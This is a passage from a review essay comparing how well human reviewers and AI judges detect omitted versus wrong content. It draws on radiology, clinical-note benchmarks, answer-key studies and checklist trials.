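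A more serious problem is that this study counted some errors as omissions even though a reader could find them from the report alone. In one example, the report says "fracture" where it should say "no fracture". The missing word makes the statement false, and the reader can catch the error by comparing it with the rest of the report. In another, the findings section describes fluid in the sinuses, but the conclusion calls the exam normal. The conclusion does leave out the fluid, but the reader can see it described a few lines above.

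Proofreading can reveal both examples, so the result shows that doctors can find gaps about as well as wrong words when the document itself reveals them. It doesn't show how well doctors find gaps that leave the document consistent, such as a tumour that a report never mentions.

Omissions that proofreading can reveal are common. When Shen and colleagues ran their best model on 800 real reports, 56 of the 117 genuine errors it found were omissions.

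Gertz and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment earlier, planting omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and position errors among 200 reports. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of all errors, attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%, and the language model GPT-4 caught 82.7%. These totals combine all the error types, so they are weak evidence about omissions in particular. They do confirm that careful readers can find most errors in a short report when they know that errors are likely.

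Unlike the radiologists, the physicians who answered patients' messages had replies to send, and most of the drafts were sound. Reviewers may look less carefully when errors are rare, which could explain part of the gap between these physicians' scores and the radiologists'.

Counts of the errors reviewers report can mislead. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scoring radiology reports, four radiologists looked for errors in reports without knowing what the researchers had planted. Of the 1,582 errors they logged, 57% were hallucinations (invented findings) and 9% were omissions. The researchers may have planted more hallucinations than omissions, so these figures don't show that hallucinations are easier to spot.

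The totals in *RadMatch* show that the radiologists missed some errors and rarely raised false alarms. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total.

The radiologists also judged 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A reviewer who noticed one of these errors in ordinary work might well have left it uncorrected, and a study that counts only corrections would record it as missed.

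### Checking a summary against a long source

A reviewer who can consult the source doesn't have to rely on memory, but still has to search the source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that marks possible errors in medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the system's help. Fox and colleagues, who collected the published figures on human detection, note that these clinicians had the source beside them, unlike the physicians in the patient-message study. This may be why the clinicians found a larger share of the omissions, but the two groups also did different work on different texts.

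There is no equally direct comparison for wrong statements. Fox and colleagues cite two physicians who classified texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain either one wrong detail or none. The physicians classified 81% and 69% of the texts correctly. Those scores also count texts without errors that the physicians correctly identified, so they can't be compared with the 50.4% of omissions that the clinicians found.

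The summaries in *CARE* show why omissions could take more work to find. In one set of hospital discharge summaries, the source averaged about 359 sentences and the summary about 36. A reviewer looking for wrong statements has about 36 sentences to check, and knows what to look for in the source each time. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read about 359 sentences, decide which ones matter and check whether the summary covers them.

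The difference almost disappears for short texts. In the radiology set, the source averaged about eight sentences and the summary about five. The two studies in which people detected both kinds of error equally well used replies to patients' messages and single radiology reports. Nobody in either study had to check a summary against hundreds of sentences, where I expect omissions to be hardest to find.

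Some apparent misses are disagreements about what a summary should contain. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently label the omissions in the same documents, then compared their labels using the F1 score, where 1 is an exact match. The score was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for consultation notes. If one clinician's labels for the consultation notes had served as the answer key, the other would have seemed to miss many omissions, even after a careful review.

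The clinicians agreed even less about which individual sentences were hallucinations than they did about omissions, partly because there were so few hallucinations. The common assumption that stated errors are matters of fact and omissions are matters of opinion is therefore too simple.

Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often human reviewers notice an allergy that is missing from the allergy list but mentioned elsewhere in the note. A reader who remembers seeing the allergy in the note could easily believe it was on the list.

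### Finding care that patients never received

Doctors who review medical records can find many omissions. For Hayward and colleagues' *Sins of Omission* (2005), trained physicians reviewed the care of 621 patients in 12 health care systems run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The physicians described every problem they saw in the quality of care, and the researchers then sorted the problems into errors of omission and commission.

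The reviewers reported 2,917 errors, an average of 4.7 per patient, and 95.7% of them were omissions. About a third of the omissions concerned diagnostic testing, such as a test that a patient needed but didn't get. A quarter concerned medical histories or physical examinations that gathered too little information, and a fifth concerned medicines that patients should have received. The reviewers rated only 27 of the errors highly serious, and 26 of those were omissions.

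These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally fail to notice what is missing, but they don't prove that omissions are easier to find than commission errors. Doctors may have failed to provide care much more often than they provided the wrong care. The reviewers may also have missed many errors of both kinds, and because nobody had planted the errors, there was no answer key to check against.

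The reviewers had two advantages over the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies. They had each patient's full inpatient and outpatient record, so they could see that a test result or prescription was missing. They also knew what good care requires. When a record lists diabetes, for example, a doctor has reason to look for regular blood tests and eye examinations, even if the record contains neither.

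A doctor checking an AI scribe's note gets less help of this kind. The doctor knows from training that every note should cover allergies, so their absence can prompt a look at the transcript. Training doesn't provide that prompt when the note leaves out the patient's fall last week or her sister's bad reaction to an anaesthetic.

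## Why AI judges miss what is absent

AI judges usually detect wrong content more easily than missing content. The physicians in the patient-message study caught both kinds of error at about the same low rate, so the gap may be specific to language models. The size of the gap depends on the model, its instructions and how much it is allowed to reason before answering.

### Finding deleted lines

The simplest test gives a model a text and a copy with some lines deleted, and asks it to list exactly those lines. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used poems, number sequences, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). It deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from the poems and number sequences, and a tenth of the changed lines from the pull requests.

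The score was F1, which combines the share of deleted lines the model lists with the share of its listed lines that were deleted. If only the first share counted, a model could get full marks by copying out the whole poem.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0% on the number sequences but only 40.0% on the pull requests, where no other model did better. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%.

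Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems, three models scored about 99.5% at finding them. The same three had scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deleted lines. Part of this gap comes from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even to a reader who never compares the two versions.

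All of these models are well out of date. In June 2026, the top places on the benchmark's web page, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still went to 2025 models, and the page listed no newer ones, so the scores are best treated as a record of past models. A short program that compares two files solves the task perfectly, and a model that can write and run code could use one. Fu and colleagues warn that a model that solves the benchmark may still miss subtler omissions, such as a missing step in an argument.

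### The attention explanation

Language models process text with a mechanism called attention. For each word, the model draws information from relevant words elsewhere in the text. It finds them by their *keys*, lists of numbers that represent the information each word can provide. Fu and colleagues suggest that models overlook deleted lines because a gap, unlike an inserted line, has no keys.

To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with a placeholder. In one version it was a note that a line was missing, and in the other it was a row of ten underscores.

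| Model | No placeholder | Words | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The gains fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A placeholder gives the attention mechanism something to attend to, but it also marks every gap, which would help a human reader too. Even with the more explicit placeholder, Claude scored only 64.9% on pull requests, so noticing the gaps was not the only difficulty.

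The deleted line still exists in the original version, where it has keys. A model can therefore look for each original line in turn in the second version, although it can't go straight to the gap. Models that reason before answering may do something like this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning averaged 5.7 times the length of the original document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that such models were reconstructing the document to find the gaps. Reasoning raised Gemini's average score from 63.6% to 71.2%, and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%.

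An experiment with images suggests that a model can register an absence internally and still not report it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether vision models can detect that an essential part of an object, such as the needle of a pressure gauge, has been removed from a photograph. The models answered correctly on 94% to 100% of the unedited photographs but often reported a removed part as visible. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated edited from original photographs with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's immediate answer. When the model reasoned before answering, it was right about only 29% of the edited photographs.

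This doesn't directly test the explanation for text, because the spot where the needle used to be still contains pixels the model can attend to. The classifier might also have picked up traces of the editing. But if the result holds, difficulty attending to gaps explains only part of the failure, and some of it occurs when the model turns what it represents into an answer.

### Clinical notes with one known omission

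An AI scribe rewords the transcript, so a judge can't check the note just by matching sentences. It has to recognise that "I come out in hives if I take aspirin" and "Allergies: aspirin" record the same fact, and notice when the note leaves out the allergy altogether. To test this, Fox and colleagues, in the study of AI judges introduced earlier, built a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error.

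The obvious candidates for an answer key were the reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations with actors or simulated patients. Fox and colleagues had AI models audit 98 of these notes against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Other discrepancies turned a guess into a certainty. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

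No clinician confirmed these discrepancies, and the clinicians who wrote the notes may have left out many facts on purpose. Still, a benchmark that treated the reference notes as complete could penalise a scribe for recording something the patient said.

Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts. An AI model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note, and the list then went through three further checks for unsupported items, misjudged importance and information from outside the transcript. On consultations that already had fact lists written by people, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts. The researchers then corrected each reference note to match the list and removed one fact to create an omission. For the comparison group, they added or altered something instead.

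Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Models from two developers checked the edited notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed. Most of the notes that failed still contained the fact or no longer read naturally.

The main tests used 495 of the pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with a commission error. In 150 of the omission pairs, no trace of the omitted fact remains. In 86, a fragment remains, and in the other 57, the note still states the fact in full elsewhere.

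### What paired discrimination measures

*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge gives a flawed note a worse score than its clean copy, with each tie counting as half. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs, the same in 63% and higher in 10%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585. A judge that guesses will average 0.5, and so will one that gives every note the same score.

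The area under the ROC curve compares flawed notes with clean notes from any consultation. Paired discrimination compares each flawed note only with its own clean copy, so a difficult or unusual consultation affects both scores alike. This pairing makes the task easier than real review, where nobody has the clean copy. Fox and colleagues therefore also showed each judge the notes one at a time and counted separately how many flawed and clean notes it flagged.

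### Eight ways to ask the same judge

Fox and colleagues used a single GPT-family model as the judge for the main tests and varied how they asked it to check a note. They told it to look for unsupported content only, or for both unsupported and missing content. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They ran each check once, or ran it eight times and averaged the answers after trimming the extremes. Combining these three choices gives eight designs.

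| Instructions cover | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commission errors | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
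| Unsupported and missing content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commission errors and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The low omission scores in the first four rows are unsurprising, since those judges' instructions never mentioned missing content. The last four rows are a better test because those judges were told to look for important omissions, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

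On single notes, the best scored design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, barely better than flagging notes at random. The yes/no judges with the wider instructions caught about 40% of the notes with omissions but also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. A clinic that used one of them would spend much of its review time on notes with nothing wrong.

Some of the omissions are debatable because the fact still appears elsewhere in the note, and not every definition counts such a fact as missing. The best design scored 0.526 on pairs where the note still contained a full second mention, which lowered its overall score. But it scored only 0.690 when the note no longer mentioned the fact at all, and 0.683 when the missing fact was critical.

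The commission errors might also have been unusually easy to catch, because Fox and colleagues planted them in an earlier round of work than most of the omissions. They checked this with MEDEC, the collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The best design's paired discrimination was 0.827 on MEDEC, compared with 0.939 on the planted commission errors. The judge found 51.3% of the flawed MEDEC texts with a 10% false-alarm rate. The planted errors seem somewhat easier, but not by enough to explain the gap with omissions.

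### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

A judge can catch more omissions by getting better at telling flawed notes from sound ones, or just by lowering its decision threshold so that it flags more notes, as with the ten scored notes earlier.

MEDEC gives a particularly clear example because none of its errors is an omission, so checking for completeness gave the judge nothing new to find. When Fox and colleagues added an instruction to do so, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the sound texts, up from 52.8%. The area under the curve was almost the same with both prompts (0.80 and 0.81), which means the judge flagged more texts without getting much better at telling flawed texts from sound ones.

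The same instruction did slightly more for omissions in the clinical notes, raising paired discrimination by 0.036 to 0.082. But in every comparison, the false-alarm rate rose along with the detection rate. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates and improved paired discrimination by about 0.05 on average.

Repeated votes helped less than the rise in correct rankings suggests. One judge had ranked 27% of pairs correctly and tied 63%. When Fox and colleagues asked it eight times and combined the scores, it ranked 43% correctly, but the share it ranked wrongly also rose, from about 10% to 16%, because averaging had mostly broken ties, some of them the wrong way. Paired discrimination rose from 0.585 to 0.634.

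Rewording produced one exception to the pattern, in a judge used in production by Composo, the evaluation-tools company where the researchers work. The judge's original prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the detection rate from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Separation improved only slightly, with paired discrimination on omissions reaching 0.556, compared with 0.886 on commission errors under the original prompt.

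Fox and colleagues also wrote the strongest single prompt they could, with eight worked examples about omissions. It scored 0.639 on omissions, about the same as the best of the eight designs, but did worse on commission errors, at 0.754. The examples may have drawn the model's attention away from wrong content.

Finally, the researchers used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a language model read what went wrong and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. The researchers set aside 47 consultations that the search never used. When they started from the best of the eight designs, the winning prompt passed its acceptance test on 20 other consultations but gained only 0.004 on the 47. That gain was too small to count as an improvement, since noise alone could change the score of a single run by about 0.06.

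To keep costs realistic, however, Fox and colleagues handicapped the search by giving the judge no reasoning budget and capping each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). That leaves the judge little room for a long, careful comparison, even when the prompt asks for one.

### More reasoning and a different model

The judge got better at finding omissions when the researchers allowed it to reason. They tested this on 151 pairs from the 47 reserved consultations, using the 0-to-10 design with the wider instructions and asking the judge once. With the same prompt throughout, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 with no reasoning to 0.641 with a medium reasoning budget and 0.670 with a high one.

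Reasoning didn't help every prompt. The handwritten prompt with eight examples rose only from 0.635 to 0.649. The prompt that gained the most, from 0.546 to 0.669, came from an earlier GEPA search and tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one. Listing and checking facts eventually restored part of the missing detection.

Reasoning didn't close the gap between omission and commission errors. It also improved discrimination on commission errors, though this comparison rests on only 20 pairs. When the omitted information was mentioned in full a second time elsewhere in the note, discrimination stayed at chance, between 0.495 and 0.546.

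A Gemini-family judge also scored lower on omissions than on commission errors. Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on it with the prompts unchanged. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commission errors, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions.

The one real difference appeared when the Gemini judge used the 0-to-10 scale with the wider instructions. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones. With the same prompt, the GPT-family judge flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively. The Gemini judge also tended to give clean notes a perfect 10, so treating any lower score as a flag would have caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%.

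That threshold was chosen after the fact and might not work on other notes. But the result suggests that the figures for the eight designs aren't a limit on AI judges in general. How well a judge detects omissions in a single note evidently depends a lot on the model. It may also depend on reasoning, because the Gemini model couldn't run with reasoning fully off and used its minimal setting.

The main judge also did better on real notes than on the constructed ones. From their census of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues took 87 notes in which the AI reviewers had verified an omission and 174 in which they had verified no error. The best of the eight designs flagged 29.9% of the first group and 9.8% of the second. Flawed notes in the census had several verified failures on average, so the judge may often have flagged a note for a wrong statement rather than for the omission.

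AI models wrote the fact lists and approved the removals, and no clinician from outside the team has confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation failures. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short, particularly since the researchers recommend their own method. However, their own production judge did badly in the tests, and they released the prompts and benchmark judgements for others to check.

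### Judges of medical advice

A study from a different group found that AI judges also have trouble recognizing incomplete medical advice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models with clinicians on two sets of chatbot answers to patients' questions. The judges' area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

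More detailed prompts mostly changed how often the judges called an answer incomplete. With one prompt that included worked examples and an explicit instruction to look for gaps, Llama 3.3 caught 47% of incomplete answers, up from 4%. DeLucia and colleagues describe such gains as shifts in the threshold, which is broadly right, but the area under the curve also changed, and a threshold shift alone would not change it. With that prompt, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

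Even when an AI judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often flagged different omissions. Their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of these cases. In one case, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged the failure to mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

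Unlike checking a clinical note, this task has no transcript that contains the missing information, so the judge has to know what good advice includes. Some of the judge's apparent errors are differences of opinion about this. When judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, they had most often flagged something that wasn't essential. DeLucia and colleagues didn't test judges on wrong statements, so their results show that judges are poor at assessing completeness, but not that they are worse at it than at finding wrong statements.

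Fox and colleagues cite one study that points the other way. *Blending human and LLM expertise* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports better F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations in the answers of mental health chatbots. But F1 depends on how common the errors are. A judge that catches 60% of flawed items and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones has an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are flawed and 0.35 when a tenth are. The result could therefore reflect a higher share of omissions in the data, and it doesn't contradict the paired comparison.

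### Judges of answer keys

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast outside medicine. The researchers gave models an answer key listing words with a given meaning and asked what to remove and what to add. Some keys contained two wrong words and others lacked two correct ones. A mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, caught 86% of the wrong words but only 15% of the missing ones. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, found 37.5% of the missing words, partly because it suggested many more words. It proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each key that was already complete.

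Chen and colleagues argue that this follows from how review works. A reviewer can check each word on the list by asking whether it belongs there, but to find a missing word, the reviewer must first think of it, which the writer of the list failed to do. This applies to human reviewers as much as to AI judges, and it doesn't depend on how attention works.

It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the contrast persisted in another test where the reviewer didn't have to come up with the missing items itself. GPT-5.1 saw 15 candidate words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied it. To find an omission, it only had to check each of the 15 words against the rule and the list.

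GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, but it also made unnecessary removals from 64% of the correct lists and unnecessary additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The subtraction is rather harsh, because GPT-5.1 gets credit only for naming the right word, while any unnecessary change counts as a false alarm. But this applies to both kinds of error, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

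Reasoning greatly improved scores on a closely related task, in which the model had to write the list itself. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.67 when writing the list and 0.93 when judging the same words one at a time. With a small reasoning budget, its score for writing the list rose to 0.98, and the gap nearly disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Chen and colleagues think reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each candidate in turn.

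Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write automatic tests that should accept every correct version of a program and reject the faulty ones. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Deciding what a clinical note should contain is probably closer to this second task, since no short rule determines which parts of a conversation matter.

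## When checklists help reviewers and when they do not

In trials, checklists have helped medical students and physicists more clearly than radiologists, and general reminders to think again have mostly made no difference. A checklist should help a human reviewer because the reviewer no longer has to think of what might be missing. Similarly, an AI judge given space to reason found more omissions when told to list the facts in a transcript and check each one.

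### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Berbaum's group had asked radiologists to say aloud what they were looking at as they read chest radiographs, and satisfaction of search unexpectedly did not appear. The researchers suspected that the radiologists had made up an informal checklist to help them decide what to describe next. In the first radiology trial, *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) therefore gave 20 readers a formal checklist. As in the standard experiment, the readers saw each of 57 radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without.

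With the checklist, the nodule no longer made readers miss other abnormalities. But the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 when radiologists talked through the same images (P < .001). Satisfaction of search is the difference in performance with and without the nodule, so it can disappear because readers do worse in both conditions. The researchers concluded that the results did not justify recommending a checklist.

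The researchers suggested that describing a search aloud lets radiologists follow their own routine, whereas a checklist imposes someone else's. But the comparison doesn't show that a checklist is worse than ordinary silent reading, because the 0.75 came from an earlier experiment in which the readers were talking.

Accuracy may also have been poor because the readers had to turn away from the image to use the checklist. The group's 2016 trial, *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, avoided this with a spoken checklist that directed the search. Twenty radiologists read 64 radiographs, half of which showed abnormalities, again with and without an added nodule. The nodule made the radiologists much more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (P < .001), just as it had in the 2015 experiment without a checklist.

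A spoken checklist therefore doesn't seem to prevent the shift in the decision threshold. The trial can't show whether looking away caused the low accuracy in 2006, because all 20 radiologists read the images only with the checklist.

### Students and physicists

Medical students found more abnormalities with a checklist. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 students to read 18 chest radiographs with or without one. The checklist covered seven anatomical areas, with potential pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses for each. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and students without it found 41.9% (p = 0.04), a difference of about three abnormalities per student.

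With 20 students in each group, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. The checklist made no clear difference on the three images with a single abnormality, where the two groups scored 27.5% and 25.0%.

The students earned points for abnormalities they found, so a student who reported more things could have scored higher without getting better at reading X-rays. The only check on this is the two normal images, which students with the checklist correctly called normal 37.5% of the time and students without it 32.5%. These figures show no sign of extra false alarms with the checklist, but each comes from only 40 readings, and both groups reported abnormalities in most readings of the normal images.

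The trial closest to reviewing AI output comes from radiotherapy. A treatment plan specifies where radiation enters a patient's body and how much each area receives, and a physicist checks it before treatment. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested a checklist for plans that an automated system had produced. Eight experienced physicists each reviewed ten plans in their usual way and, two weeks later, ten others with the checklist. Half the plans in each set contained a planted error. The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it.

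All eight physicists used the checklist second, when they had more practice with the system's reports, so some of the 20-point gain may have come from that practice.

The first checklist had 90 items, and 80% of the physicists who answered a survey said it was too long. Many items repeated professional guidelines the physicists already followed. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items, keeping the checks for errors that automated planning was likely to cause. They tested the short version on 14 trainee physicists, this time randomly assigning who used it. The eight trainees without the checklist caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70%).

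The second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and it may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors per trainee without the checklist, which would be 23 errors, or 58%, instead of 21. Some trainees dropped out of the checklist group, which left the groups unequal. If the less diligent ones left, those who remained would have done better even without a checklist.

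Most of the planted errors were wrong values: treatment of the wrong side of the body, poor coverage of the target, incorrect dose scaling and a misplaced reference point. Only the fifth error, a failure to identify the isocentre (the point where the radiation beams meet), resembles an omission. The trial is therefore good evidence that a checklist can improve the review of automated work, but it offers little evidence about whether a checklist helps reviewers notice missing content.

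The researchers also chose the planted errors from the same risk analysis they had used to write the checklist. A reviewer in a clinic will sometimes meet an error that nobody foresaw, so the checklist will probably help less in practice.

A smaller trial found no benefit from a checklist alongside AI. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) showed 14 radiographers five X-ray examinations of bones and joints, each with a map of the areas an AI system had focused on. The radiographers gave a diagnosis for each, then read the same five again with a checklist. Eleven got the same number right as before, and three got fewer right. Their combined total fell from 51 correct diagnoses out of 70 to 47.

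The checklist was meant to stop people from relying too heavily on the AI, but the test could not show whether it did. The AI was right on only 57.1% of the researchers' clinical images, and the test included only examinations that the AI had diagnosed correctly. A radiographer who trusted it completely would have scored 100%, so new doubts about its answers could only lower scores. Before the second reading, the radiographers had also committed themselves to a diagnosis of the same images.

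### Naming what to look for

People can overlook something very large when their task directs their attention elsewhere, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When asked directly afterwards whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 said no. Fifteen also missed swollen lymph nodes.

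The researchers then gave the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities were present. This time only one missed the breast mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either abnormality in the normal scan, so they weren't just marking abnormalities as present without checking.

Williams and colleagues describe the second task as a search for a broader range of abnormalities, but it came with a checklist that included "a breast mass", along with lymph node disease, lung nodules, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, left the second study out because its participants knew to look for the mass. The result suggests that naming the abnormality helped a great deal. It is weak evidence of what would have happened if the researchers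 had just asked whether anything was wrong.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The first group marked nodules in seven scans on a laboratory laptop, while the second read two scans online on their own computers and didn't have to mark anything. These differences could easily explain some misses, but probably not a fall from 66% to 3%.

Naming abnormalities may also have prompted false alarms. In the scan with the breast mass, 14 of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which isn't among the abnormalities the researchers describe in that scan. If the patient didn't have pneumonia, almost half of the radiologists raised a false alarm.

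The experiment was a more realistic version of a well-known 2013 one in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lung nodule, into the last of five CT scans. Hults and colleagues report that 20 of 24 radiologists and all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla while looking for nodules. According to Brady, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it.

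The breast mass is better evidence about medical work than the gorilla, because radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas. Experience made no detectable difference to whether they saw the mass. Those who missed it had worked for about as many years as those who saw it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest.

Brain scans provide similar evidence. Hults and colleagues describe a study of 60 patients who all had a known type of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists instructed to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, which raised the share of patients with a detected lesion from 65% to about 93%. Because the study included no healthy patients, it can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

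Directing attention doesn't always work. In another experiment in the same review, radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were liver donors or kidney donors. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities. Perhaps naming an organ leaves too much to search for, whereas "a breast mass" specifies the abnormality.

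### Reminders, separate questions and forced answers

In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) developed a laboratory task to study this kind of miss without radiologists. Participants memorised three specific pictures, such as one of a particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture or hats. They then searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of the six targets. The specific pictures stood in for the disease a radiologist has been asked to look for, and the categories stood in for anything else worth reporting. When both kinds of target were equally common, participants missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the category targets.

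Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried three ways of reducing the category misses. The first was to add reminders to the middle third of the experiment. After every ten searches, a red box marked one object, usually a category target, and the participant said whether it was a target. Participants missed no fewer category targets in that third than before or after it, even when they had only one category to remember.

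They recognised 98% of the category targets inside the red boxes, so they remembered the categories, but they failed to notice the same sort of object when they had to search for it.

Next, the researchers asked two questions about each display, first whether it contained any specific targets and then whether it contained any category targets. Participants took a little over two seconds to answer the first question and about one second to answer the second. They seem to have done most of their searching before the second question appeared, and they still missed 35% of the category targets.

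Finally, the researchers listed all six targets beside the display, and participants had to click yes or no for each one before they could continue. The share of category targets they missed fell to about 18%. Each item on the list is a *closed check*, a question that requires the reviewer to say whether one named item is present.

| Procedure | Searches with a category target | Category targets missed |
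|---|---|---|
| No aid, category targets rare | 10% | 36.6% |
| No aid, category targets as common as specific ones | 25% | 23% and 27% in two experiments |
| Reminders, six targets to remember | 10% | 30% |
| Reminders, two targets to remember | 10% | 26% |
| One question for each kind of target | 10% | 35% |
| A yes or no for each of six targets | 18% | about 18% |

The closed checks may not explain all of the improvement. People miss rare targets more often, and category targets appeared in 18% of the displays in the last experiment, compared with 10% in the earlier ones. But participants without any aid missed at least 23% of category targets even when these appeared in a quarter of the displays, so the higher frequency probably explains only part of the drop in misses. The experiments also had different participants, 11 in the last and 12 in each of the others.

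With the closed checks, the average search lasted about 8.5 seconds, nearly three times as long as with two questions. Participants spent much of that time making at least seven mouse clicks. Nartker and colleagues point out that a few extra seconds would hardly matter for a scan that takes several minutes to read, but that doubling the reading time would probably be unacceptable. They also expect that doctors would rebel if they had to answer a question about every possible abnormality in an abdomen.

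Even when participants had to answer for each target, they missed almost one category target in five, even though the pictures were clear photographs of everyday objects. A person can click "no" without looking properly. But finding a specific target didn't make participants miss more category targets. They missed 18.1% of those shown beside a specific target and 18.5% of those shown alone.

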